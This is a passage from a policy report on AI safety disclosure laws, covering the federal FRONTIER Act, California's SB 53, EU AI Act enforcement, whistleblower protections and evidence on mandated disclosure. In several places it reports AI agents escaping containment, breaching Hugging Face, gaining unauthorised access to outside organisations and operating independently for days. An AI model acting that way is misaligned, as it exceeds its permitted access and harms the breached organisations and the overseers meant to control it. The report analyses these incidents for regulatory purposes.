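Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that labour unions, consumer advocates and House Democrats opposed the draft. A safety group thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quoted Representative Chip Roy, a conservative Republican, calling federal preemption a "non-starter". In December, Newsweek reported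 that nobody had formally introduced the draft.

### The FRONTIER Act

On 23 July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the part on frontier models as a separate bill, H.R. 9925, with two more sponsors from each party. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers by size, and each group also has the duties of the groups above it in the table.

| Developer | Definition | Main duties |
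|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Has trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Transparency report at each major release; report of a critical safety incident within 72 hours |
| Large | Also had over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the past 36 months | Published framework; yearly compliance audit; quarterly summary of risks from internal use; registration |
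| Very large | Also had over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending over the same period | Continuing assessment by a licensed verifier, with a report at least every six months |

A company must meet both of the federal bill's financial tests to face stricter requirements. A laboratory that spent $3 billion on research but earned $30 million would need neither a framework nor an audit, however capable its models were. California's AB 1 would cover that laboratory under its spending test. Federal officials could raise the federal bill's thresholds but not lower them, which is a weakness if better algorithms let developers build dangerous models with less computing power.

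The definition of an accident is much broader than California's. Theft of model weights and loss of control would count even if nobody was hurt. The breach of Hugging Face would almost certainly have qualified. OpenAI found evidence of its agents' role on 20 July, so its report would have been due by about 23 July.

The bill contains two kinds of audit. The yearly audit, as in Illinois, checks whether a large developer followed its own framework. The verifier of a very large developer would also judge whether the framework is good enough, meaning that the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Such a developer could no longer pass by following a weak framework of its own. Federal officials would also set minimum requirements for every framework. But "benefits outweigh risks" is vague, and two competent verifiers could easily disagree about whether a framework meets that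 standard.

Developers would still choose and pay both kinds of auditor. The bill includes safeguards meant to limit the pressure this puts on verifiers. Verifiers would need a federal licence, which they could lose if they stopped being independent or approved models that proved inadequately safe. They would send each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not negotiate changes first. If a verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could suspend the model.

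The bill also improves on SB 53's treatment of redactions. A developer that redacted its framework or transparency report would have to send the government the full text. Officials who thought a redaction in a verifier's report was excessive could ask for a review, but the bill does not require the company to restore the passage afterward.

### What would happen to state laws?

The FRONTIER Act would bar states from adopting or enforcing rules that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning outside audits, incident reporting or transparency about catastrophic risk. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets, though a state could argue that duties already in force are not "new". Unlike the June draft, the bill sets no end date for preemption.

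AB 2013 would probably survive the federal bill, because it does not concern catastrophic risk. The bill would probably block AB 1's state-assigned evaluators. California's SB 27, by Senator Josh Becker, would require monthly reports on how developers divide their computing among research, reducing risk and serving customers. The federal bill might well block those reports too, since they concern how a developer manages risk.

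The timing creates a serious problem. The bill gives no later date for preemption, so state duties would presumably end when it became law, but several of the federal replacements would start later. Suppose the president signed it on 1 March 2027:

| Duty | State rule | Latest start of the federal rule |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reports | Ends 1 March 2027 | 28 August 2027, when the reporting system is due |
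| Safety framework | Ends 1 March 2027 | 1 March 2028 |
| Compliance audit | Illinois rule, due in January 2028, never starts | 1 March 2028 |
| Verifier's assessment | None | A year after the first licensed verifier is available |

For up to a year, a developer could change or abandon its framework without breaking state or federal law. Congress could fix this with one sentence keeping each state duty in force until its federal equivalent takes effect.

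### One national rule or several state ones?

The bill's sponsors argue that a national standard would spare companies from following different rules in each state. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) quotes Representative Scott Peters, a Democrat, on the danger of a "fifty-state patchwork". Representative Scott Franklin, a Republican, adds that the spending thresholds protect smaller companies from red tape. Two other good reasons for a federal rule are that frontier models cross state lines as soon as a company releases them, and that a federal office can compare an accident report with classified intelligence, which OES cannot normally do.

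OpenAI supports parts of the bill. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reported in September that this was the first time the company had backed a federal requirement for outside assessment. Representative Suhas Subramanyam, one of the bill's sponsors, calls it "not perfect". After the Hugging Face breach, he wanted to add rules on containing models, according to Kelley (2026) in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*.

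The patchwork argument is weaker for frontier transparency than for AI law in general, because New York and Illinois copied most of California's text. Differences between the states have also been useful. Illinois required audits, and IAPP observes that the June draft built on that idea within days of the Illinois legislature's vote. A permanent federal rule would end such experiments, and Congress might take years to correct a mistake. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, told Newsweek that the state's continued leadership was "critical".

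Under the bill, state attorneys general could choose to receive reports and could sue companies that broke the federal rules, so enforcement would not depend entirely on one administration. But if federal officials set weak minimum requirements, no state could set stronger ones.

The bill requires more of the largest developers than any state law now in force, so some preemption is a reasonable concession. Permanent preemption is harder to justify. Congress could let states go beyond the federal minimum, or could make preemption expire after three years, as in the June draft, unless Congress voted to renew it. Either approach would make the rules less uniform but keep pressure on the federal office to do its job.

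Congress is unlikely to settle the matter soon. As of early September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed no action beyond referral to two House committees. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that none of those bills had reached the House floor by 17 September. A new Congress begins on 3 January 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not become law by then.

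A federal statute would raise the same free-speech problem, because the First Amendment binds Congress as well as the states. If the Ninth Circuit rules broadly for xAI, developers could use the same reasoning against the frameworks and transparency reports that the FRONTIER Act would require. The bill's audits might be easier to defend, since the opinion about risk would be the verifier's and not the developer's. But the developer would have to post a redacted version of the verifier's report on its own website, which could still be challenged as compelled speech. Having the government publish the report instead would largely avoid that objection.

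## How are missing or false disclosures found and punished?

Even if a disclosure law survives the courts and Congress, companies have little financial reason to obey it unless breaking it costs more than obeying it. In 1968 the economist Gary Becker modelled the expected cost of an offence as the chance of being caught multiplied by the penalty. For a large AI developer, both are small in the US states. The European Union's maximum fine is hundreds of times higher, but its officials have only begun to use their powers.

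### What a violation costs

SB 53 penalizes a large frontier developer that fails to publish or send a required document, makes a prohibited false statement, fails to report an incident, or breaks its own safety framework. The penalty is up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the attorney general can sue for it. The enacted text, reproduced in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, does not contain the $10 million maximum that some summaries give.

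New York will allow penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427*. The limits were $10 million and $30 million before the 2026 amendments, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains. Illinois copied New York's lower limits, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. Both states can also charge $1,000 a day for a missing or uncorrected disclosure statement, and they bar private lawsuits over violations.

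The AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of a developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same maximum applies to a developer that ignores a formal request for information, gives a misleading answer or refuses access to a model.

The table applies these maximums to a company with $20 billion in yearly revenue that commits one violation and has a one-in-ten chance of being caught and fined.

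| Law | Maximum fine | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | $1 million | $100,000 |
| New York or Illinois, first violation | $1 million | $100,000 |
| New York or Illinois, later violation | $3 million | $300,000 |
| AI Act | $600 million | $60 million |

The company takes in about $2.3 million an hour, so the expected cost is less than three minutes' revenue under SB 53 and a little more than a day's revenue under the AI Act.

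Suppose the company's framework promises a test that would delay a release by a week, and the delay would cost $5 million in profit. That is more than SB 53's maximum fine for one violation, so the company would save money by skipping the test even if it were certain to be caught. Under the AI Act, a chance of just under 1% of being caught would be enough for the expected fine to exceed the savings. Better detection is therefore worth much more in Europe, where raising the chance from 10% to 20% adds $60 million to the expected fine, compared with $100,000 in California.

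These figures assume the maximum fine, and real fines could be much lower. In California, the total could also be higher if the attorney general counted several violations. The penalty clause does not specify whether a report that is 30 days late is one violation or 30. With a one-in-ten chance of being fined, however, it would take 50 violations at the full $1 million each for the expected fine to match the $5 million saved by skipping the test.

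Besides paying the fine, a company that is caught may have to hand over internal records in a lawsuit, and its business customers may leave. These additional costs could easily exceed $1 million, but they too depend on someone discovering the violation.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

A developer that makes vague promises is harder to punish for breaking them. A company that promises 30 days of outside testing and completes 25 has broken SB 53, but the attorney general would struggle to prove a violation by a company that promises "appropriate" outside testing and does almost none. Larger fines alone would make this problem worse, because they would make precise promises riskier without requiring anyone to make them.

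The first public accusation under SB 53 involved this kind of dispute over wording. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first it treated as "High" in cybersecurity under its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that the framework therefore required safeguards against misalignment, such as a model deceiving its developer or sabotaging research, and that OpenAI had apparently not put them in place.

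OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) calls the framework's wording "ambiguous" and explains that the company meant to require these safeguards only when high hacking ability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI did not claim that it had put all of the safeguards in place. The card describes monitoring of the model's internal use, but acknowledges that this happened after the fact and would not be adequate for a formal report on safeguards. Whether OpenAI complied therefore depends largely on whether the framework required the safeguards.

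*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) quotes an OpenAI spokesperson as saying the company is "confident in our compliance". The spokesperson said the model had not shown long-range autonomy in substitute tests, and that internal experts had confirmed this. Yet OpenAI admits in its own card that it had no robust test for this ability. The Midas Project argued that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode rejected the claim that the wording was ambiguous.

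The system card itself contains evidence that favours the critics. The federal testing centre CAISI observed the model still making progress on difficult hacking tasks after "tens of hours of analysis". This does not prove long-range autonomy, because the card does not explain how much people guided the model during that time, but it weakens OpenAI's conclusion.

OpenAI's interpretation may have been sincere. SB 53 excuses false statements made reasonably and in good faith, but its penalty clause has no similar exception for a developer that breaks its framework. A court would therefore have to decide what the framework required. Courts often interpret an unclear contract against the party that wrote it, and legislators could adopt the same rule for safety frameworks. A developer would then have a reason to clarify its framework before releasing a model. OpenAI instead explained what its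 framework meant in a document published with the model.

Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 lets a company choose its own plan and change it when needed. The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the law but could not confirm or deny an investigation. Prosecutors normally give this answer, but it means the public cannot tell whether officials rejected the complaint, are still examining it, or never took it up.

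The Hugging Face breach in July revived the argument. In Nolan (2026), *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...*, Johnston pointed out that the models had operated independently for days and asked where the safeguards were now. He and others thought the models had reached "Critical", the framework's highest level, at which OpenAI promises to halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards. But one definition of that level refers to finding unknown flaws "of all severity levels", and Johnston acknowledged that the flaws used in the breach might not qualify. OpenAI did not answer the question directly.

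According to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), OpenAI announced in August that another model, Astra, had reached a critical threshold for cyberattacks, and that the company had paused some internal work until it could add stronger security. So a threshold in a framework can affect what a company does, but OpenAI was still the first to decide whether a model had reached it.

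### Europe's first cases

The European Commission may soon test whether it can fine a developer for what happens before a model's release. It is investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach, and Anthropic over a model that reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorised access to three organisations. Both companies had voluntarily given the AI Office documents. The Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), which draws on a Euronews report. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, said in October that its requests to developers of advanced models covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring of how people use models.

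In early December, Bloomberg reported that the European Commission was preparing formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic and could open them that month or delay them until January. A Commission spokesperson said only that officials were assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

Lawyers dispute whether the AI Act covers the incidents. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) identifies this as the main question in the case. Article 2(8) excludes "research, testing or development activity" on a model before a company puts it on the market or into service. On a plain reading, this protects a company that was testing an unreleased model when the model escaped.

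The Commission could answer that testing GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the attack, was not pre-release activity. OpenAI had recently released Sol, so this argument would hold if the model was already on the European market when the attack began. The Commission could also rely on Article 55's duty to assess risks that arise during development. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

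The exclusion also does not cover "testing in real world conditions". The attack took place in the real world, but OpenAI had planned a closed test, so an argument based on this exception looks weaker. Another argument, made by Apollo Research, is that the Act begins to apply once a company deploys a system internally. That would cover a model that helps staff write code every day, but not necessarily one still undergoing its first tests.

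The case involving Sol therefore seems stronger than one based only on the unreleased model. Even if the Commission wins on this point, the companies could object to fines for events before 2 August 2026, when it gained the power to impose them. By then, their duties under the Act had applied for almost a year.

Political pressure could also discourage a large fine. Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies after it announced an €890 million fine against Google under a different law. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the groups urging the Commission to use its powers early, thinks the first three to six months of enforcement will set the tone for years. If officials threaten fines of hundreds of millions but never impose them, companies will stop factoring in the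 full amount.

### Who has time to look?

The AI Office has 145 staff in six teams, a Commission official told Soares. Its compliance team has 34 people and its safety team has 38, though the Code's drafters wanted 100 for safety alone. The Commission has asked for 38 more staff in the 2027 budget, which would bring the safety team to 76 if all of them joined it.

If 15 companies build models covered by the Code's safety chapter, the two teams have fewer than five people per company, and these people also have other work. The Office can draw on a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, according to Verdict, a business technology site. These experts can help officials judge a difficult test, but they do not read companies' reports full time. Touzet sensibly recommends concentrating on the few developers with the most capable models.

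California divides oversight of AI disclosures between the Office of Emergency Services, which also handles wildfires and earthquakes, and the attorney general, who also enforces the state's other laws. SB 53 does not require either office to hire technical staff. An official who cannot recognise a badly designed test may not notice when a transparency report gives false reassurance.

New York's new office should be better placed to notice problems, because developers must help pay for it and it will deal only with this subject. The office may share incident reports and risk summaries with the attorney general, according to Wiley's alert on the RAISE Act. But it can fine companies only over disclosure statements, and must leave other violations to the attorney general.

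Officials also cannot find an incident that the company has missed. OpenAI asked California in August to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for serious events, such as breaking into computer systems. The requirement would address a weakness in SB 53, whose reporting deadline starts only when a developer discovers an incident. Darren Kimura, who runs an AI software company, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the cost could form a "moat" protecting OpenAI from smaller competitors. California could reduce that risk by limiting the duty to large developers, which are better able to pay.

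Monitoring records would also help officials compare companies. In July, KQED reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers that had publicly disclosed containment failures. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI may have disclosed none because their models never escaped, because nobody noticed, or because the companies chose not to tell anyone. Employees can often tell which explanation is right, while outsiders cannot.

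### How OpenAI discouraged former staff from speaking

In May 2024, the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise the company or reveal that the agreements existed. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned, which for some were worth millions of dollars. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left over safety concerns, refused to sign even though he believed he was giving up most of his family's wealth.

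Sam Altman apologised and said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's earned shares. The company released former employees from the promises. But the threat may have kept former staff from giving warnings even if OpenAI never carried it out, and nobody can know how many they withheld.

The next month, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking companies to stop enforcing such agreements against people who raise concerns about risk. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were inadequate because they focus on illegal activity, while many of the risks they worried about were not yet regulated. In July, whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, that OpenAI's agreements could discourage staff from contacting federal regulators.

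### Whom SB 53 protects

SB 53 bars frontier developers from retaliating against a "covered employee" who reports certain dangers, and from using contracts or policies to prevent such reports. According to the statute's text on the legal database Counsel Stack, the employee may report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem, but the list does not include journalists or OES. An agreement like OpenAI's could therefore no longer block a protected report to the attorney general, but this chapter of the law would not stop a company from enforcing such an agreement against someone who spoke to a newspaper.

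A covered employee is responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has violated SB 53 or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk.

Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports. They must give the person who made a report monthly updates on it, according to the text at FindLaw. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* explains that officers and directors must receive the reports and the company's responses at least quarterly, but a person accused of wrongdoing must not receive the report about them. Quarterly reporting makes it harder for senior managers to claim later that nobody told them, but it does not guarantee that they will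 act. In a small safety team, the details of a report may also reveal who wrote it.

An employee who suffers retaliation can sue without an official taking up the case, and can recover legal fees. This is an important exception to the attorney general's control over enforcement.

*California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports criticism that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards. An early version of the bill had also covered contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on these risks. Leaving them out matters because developers use outside specialists to test models, and these specialists may see a problem before permanent staff do. Most engineers are not covered employees either, even though one who maintains servers might be the first to notice an agent using stolen passwords.

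An older state law reduces this gap. LawAI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), a set of comments on the draft of the California Report, notes that section 1102.5 of the Labor Code protects all employees who report violations of law to a government agency or within their company. SB 53 makes it illegal for a large developer to violate its own framework, so any of its employees who report such a violation can claim this protection. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* adds that all employees can most likely also use the anonymous channel to report violations.

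Contractors lack clear protection, and so do employees outside the safety team who report a danger that breaks no law. The second group is larger than it may seem because SB 53 requires so little. If a company never promised to keep its test environments closed, an engineer who reports that agents can reach the internet may have no violation to point to. A vague framework therefore makes a company harder to fine and gives fewer of its employees legal protection when they speak up.

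Illinois adopted similar whistleblower rules, and Wilson Sonsini notes that Connecticut has also done so. New York dropped them from its frontier AI law.

### Secrets, Brussels and Congress

An employee who reports a safety failure may need to reveal a trade secret, such as how the company trained the model. The Defend Trade Secrets Act protects people from liability under federal and state trade-secret law when they give a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. It also protects people who include the secret in a court filing under seal.

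This immunity protects contractors as well as employees. A company that leaves notice of the immunity out of a worker's confidentiality agreement cannot later win extra damages or legal fees from that worker in a federal trade-secret case. But the immunity does not stop an employer from dismissing someone, and it does not cover leaks to the press. It also requires a suspected violation of law, so it may not help someone who wants to report a danger that no law addresses.

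In November 2025 the EU's AI Office opened a secure online tool that lets people with a professional connection to a developer report suspected violations of the AI Act directly to the office. They can write in any official EU language and remain anonymous while exchanging further messages with officials. Investigators can therefore ask follow-up questions, such as which test a company skipped or where it keeps the results.

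Since 2 August 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive has also covered violations of the AI Act. The directive protects contractors, former workers and job applicants as well as current employees. A researcher in San Francisco could send the AI Office a tip, but might not be able to rely on European law if an American employer retaliated. This is a serious gap because most frontier developers are based in the United States.

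The proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act would partly fill this gap. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the bill in May 2025 with support from both parties. It would protect employees and contractors who report AI-related violations of federal law, security vulnerabilities, or a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. Those who suffered retaliation could seek reinstatement and double back pay, and employment contracts could not waive these rights.

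The bill's main advantage over existing protections is that it covers dangers that break no law. It also does not require a danger to involve 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Employers could still dispute whether a danger is "substantial and specific", since an employee often sees only part of the evidence. Like the FRONTIER Act, the bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it by early January.

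### Consumer law and the stock market

Governments can also use laws other than transparency laws to punish false safety claims. Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in June 2026. The Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* alleges that the company concealed serious risks of ChatGPT and suppressed internal safety warnings. The state seeks up to $10,000 per violation, among other remedies, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026).

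Small penalties could add up, because a product with millions of users could produce a great many violations. A court that found 60,000 violations could impose $600 million, as much as the AI Act's maximum for the company in the earlier example. Florida would first have to prove its allegations and persuade the court to count violations this way. Consumer law also applies more readily to a company's claims about a public chatbot than to its silence about a model that only its employees use.

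The attorneys general of California and Delaware can also put pressure on OpenAI. They obtained 20 concessions when they allowed it to restructure as a public benefit corporation, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that scrutinises the restructuring. One concession obliges directors to consider only the company's mission when making safety and security decisions. These agreements do not bind any other frontier developer.

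If OpenAI and Anthropic list their shares on a US stock exchange, investors could become another group with the money and motive to challenge false statements. A company must describe its main risks in a registration statement before it sells shares to the public. Investors can sue over a materially false statement in that document without proving the company intended to deceive them. After the listing, they can sue over other false or misleading statements if they prove intent or, in most courts, recklessness.

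Suppose a company worth $500 billion falsely claims that outside experts approved its safeguards, and its market value falls by 2%, or $10 billion, when the truth comes out. Only some shareholders could recover losses, mainly those who bought while the false claim was inflating the share price, but their claims could still be far larger than SB 53's maximum fine.

Securities law also rewards people who report violations. If the SEC collects more than $1 million in penalties with the help of original information from a whistleblower, it must normally pay that person 10% to 30% of the money. SB 53 offers no reward. The SEC also forbids agreements that stop people from contacting it about possible violations of securities law, even at unlisted companies.

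A listed company must report a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to a reasonable investor. The Hugging Face attack might have qualified if OpenAI had been listed, because the agents also compromised OpenAI's own systems. But an escape that endangered people outside the company without threatening its profits might not qualify.

Companies have no general duty to tell investors everything important. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that silence alone does not violate the main rule against misleading investors. A developer would therefore risk more by publishing false safety test results than by publishing none. Google's parent company was already publicly traded when Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a system card.

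## Does required disclosure change what companies do?

Required disclosure has sometimes improved how companies in older industries behave, mainly when someone with power over them used the information. However, the most famous successes look weaker now than they did at first. AI developers' disclosures have so far had a clearer effect on lawmakers and prosecutors than on the developers' own safeguards.

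### The Toxics Release Inventory

Since 1987, US manufacturing plants with ten or more full-time employees have had to report their releases of each listed toxic chemical they make or use above a threshold amount. The EPA publishes the figures in a database called the Toxics Release Inventory. The law doesn't require plants to reduce their releases, but reported releases fell by more than 45% between 1988 and 1994.

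Nobody tracked these toxic releases before 1987, so researchers cannot compare the trend before and after the law. Bui (2005), in *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions*, looked for causes other than disclosure by linking petroleum refineries' reports to census data on their production and spending. The refineries had become substantially cleaner, and not by switching to unlisted chemicals. But much of the improvement was a by-product of ordinary limits on other pollutants. Refineries that spent more on controlling those pollutants also released fewer toxic chemicals.

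Earlier studies found that share prices of dirtier companies fell when the EPA published the data. Those studies treated each company's fall as separate evidence, although all the data came out on the same day and other news could have moved many shares together. After correcting for this, Bui found no significant effect on oil companies' share prices. Refineries were cleaner in states with stricter rules on toxic chemicals, such as statewide reduction goals. Bui therefore thinks disclosure worked mainly by giving state and local governments data they could use to regulate.

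Some of the reported decline was not a real reduction in releases. *The Political Economy of Transparency* (Fung, Weil and colleagues, 2004) notes that some manufacturers merely changed their definitions or how they estimated releases. *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (Marchi and Hamilton, 2006) compared plants' reports with readings from the EPA's air monitors, which did not always show similar reductions.

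Marchi and Hamilton also checked the reports against Benford's law, which says that in many kinds of data, about 30% of figures begin with 1 and fewer than 5% with 9. Reports on lead and nitric acid did not fit this pattern, which suggests that plants were not estimating those releases accurately. But regulators can improve such data. *Evidence That the Accuracy of Self-Reported Lead Emissions Data Improved* (2014) found that lead reports became significantly more accurate after the EPA changed its rule on lead in 2001.

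### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station showed hidden-camera footage of dirty restaurant kitchens. A month later, the county voted to make restaurants display their hygiene grade in the window. Inspectors had visited restaurants for years, but customers had not seen the results at the door.

*The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) studied the county's inspections from 1996 to 1998, along with restaurants' tax records and hospital admissions across California. Cities within the county adopted the rule at different times, which helped separate its effect from general trends. Inspection scores rose by about 5%. Scores had made no difference to revenue before the rule, but restaurants with an A now earned about 5% more than those with a B. Hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by 20%, which suggests that scores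 didn't rise just because inspectors graded more generously.

*New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) concluded that the evidence does not support the 20% figure. The largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had hit Southern California before grading began, so illness was likely to fall even without grading. The method used to produce that figure also found a drop in neighbouring counties that had not changed their grading.

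Jin and Leslie (2019), in a reply of the same title, maintained that admissions in Los Angeles fell compared with central and northern California. They acknowledged that the fall was not significant compared with the rest of Southern California, and suggested that the rule might have improved hygiene there too. That is possible, but the end of the outbreak explains the regional pattern at least as well.

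Grades may still have prevented some illness, despite the reanalysis. A few outbreaks cause most of the hospital admissions, and *The False Promise of Simple Information Disclosure* (2017), an earlier version of the reanalysis, acknowledged that its improved methods could miss even a substantial effect. The evidence that customers responded to grades is stronger than the evidence that fewer people got sick. The grades may also have become less reliable. The Transparency Policy Project reports some evidence that inspectors became more lenient, and cites research that found grade inflation in San Diego.

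### Report cards that harmed patients

In the early 1990s New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates for coronary bypass surgery. A surgeon could improve a published rate by operating better or by turning away the sickest patients.

Dranove, Kessler, McClellan and Satterthwaite compared trends in the two states with trends elsewhere, using data on nearly all elderly American heart attack patients from 1987 to 1994. According to NBER's *Health Care Report Cards May Fail Patients* (2002), a summary of their work, providers shifted surgery towards healthier patients, who gained no measurable health benefit from it. Sicker patients received less heart surgery of every kind and had more heart failure and repeat heart attacks. Teaching hospitals took a larger share of the difficult cases, which was an advantage, but the researchers concluded that the report cards left patients worse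 off overall, at least in the short run.

### When disclosure works

Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil explain these mixed results with what they call an action cycle. A law makes a company publish information. Someone has to notice the information, understand it and act differently because of it. The company then has to notice that response and care enough to change its conduct in the way legislators hoped. If any step fails, the policy fails. In *Full Disclosure* (2007), they examined 18 disclosure policies and found that such policies were frequently ineffective or counterproductive.

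Restaurant grades suit this cycle well because customers see a single letter while choosing where to eat and can go to another restaurant nearby. A 1999 estimate put deaths from medical errors at 44,000 to 98,000 a year, but state systems for disclosing those errors suit the cycle badly. Fung and colleagues explain that officials struggled to distinguish errors from other bad outcomes, patients often had little choice of hospital, and few people witnessed the errors. AI accidents present similar difficulties because experts disagree about whether an agent deceived its developer, the victims may not be the developer's customers, and the developer holds most of the evidence.

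*Targeting Transparency* (Weil, Graham and Fung, 2013) advises governments to consider other policies when a risk has no agreed measure, when nobody can communicate it clearly, or when an agency lacks the capacity to oversee disclosure. All three problems affect frontier AI to some degree.

### The case against mandated disclosure

In a summary of *More Than You Wanted to Know*, his book with Carl Schneider, Omri Ben-Shahar (2014) calls mandated disclosure perhaps "the most common and least successful regulatory technique in American law". People facing a complicated decision rarely want to study it, and simpler forms have not helped much. Even a good form competes with all the others. US officials carefully redesigned a mortgage disclosure, but borrowers still receive it among at least 50 forms when they complete a loan. Each new disclosure law uses up some of the public's limited attention,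 and legislators seldom take this into account.

Critics reply that this argument covers only one purpose of disclosure. Bubb, in *TMI?*, accepts much of it where disclosure is meant to help people make careful decisions, but would test each policy rather than presume they all fail. Craswell (2013), in *Static Versus Dynamic Disclosures*, points out that disclosure can also give sellers a reason to improve their products.

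Required disclosure may lead companies to improve even when customers can't easily respond. An essay in The Regulatory Review, a legal publication, cites a rule that made US water utilities tell customers about contaminants. Large utilities cut their total violations by 30% to 44%, although households could hardly switch suppliers. Some companies also promised to cut toxic releases by as much as 90% before their first disclosure reports came out. Another essay in the same publication defends financial reporting, in which accountants certify companies' figures and investors can sue over lies.

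In *Response to Disclosurites*, Schneider and Ben-Shahar (2015) answered their critics by again calling for an end to "useless" disclosure requirements. Their strongest examples are notices to ordinary consumers, so their argument applies more to a label on a chatbot than to a safety report for experts.

Ben-Shahar also argues that reviewers and other intermediaries do not need mandated disclosures to do their work. This is often true of products that reviewers can buy and test, but much less true of an AI model that only its developer can use, or of tests the developer ran before adding safeguards.

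### Who reads AI developers' documents?

Few ordinary users are likely to read a whole system card, and even specialists may struggle to compare several. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined the documentation for five frontier models and 100 model cards on Hugging Face, and found 947 different section names. Information about usage appeared under 97 of them. Software can do some of the reading, as the same project used language models to score the documentation of 50 models for less than $3 in total.

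Journalists and watchdog groups understand developers' disclosures well enough to embarrass a company, and have done so. Google published a model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro after Fortune reported that it was missing, though Google may have planned to publish one anyway. Researchers use disclosures to compare developers, as the Foundation Model Transparency Index does, but they have little power over a company that ignores a low score.

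Business customers and insurers have more financial power, and companies that sell AI mainly to businesses disclose more. An insurer could charge a careless developer more or refuse to cover it. Hoefer expects incident records to help insurers learn which controls reduce risk, and *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) argues that disclosure requirements would help them too. Both describe what insurers could do with better information rather than what they have already done with system cards.

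Legislators and other officials have left the clearest record of acting on disclosures.

| Disclosure | What followed | How strong is the link? |
|---|---|---|
| Research showing how little developers disclosed, cited in the California Report of June 2025 | SB 53, then similar laws in New York and Illinois | Strong, since SB 53's sponsor said the bill built on the report |
| OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | A watchdog's complaint that OpenAI had broken its framework | Strong for the complaint, but officials announced no action |
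| OpenAI's statement that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, July 2026 | State and European inquiries, and proposals to broaden incident reporting | Strong, because Hugging Face had not known who was responsible |
| OpenAI's announcement that Astra had reached a critical threshold for cyberattacks, August 2026 | A pause in some internal work until OpenAI added security | Unclear, because the danger itself gave OpenAI a reason to pause |
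| Anthropic's account of its model's visa applications, October 2026 | A White House demand for immediate disclosure of incidents | Fairly strong, because the demand came within days |

According to Hoefer, after Anthropic's disclosure the White House's new Super Intelligence Force told developers to report incidents immediately. A few days later, it put a senior defence official in charge of designing a reporting process. The next day, three federal agencies published their voluntary guidance on incidents. The disclosure probably did not prompt that guidance, since agencies seldom draft a detailed technical document in a week.

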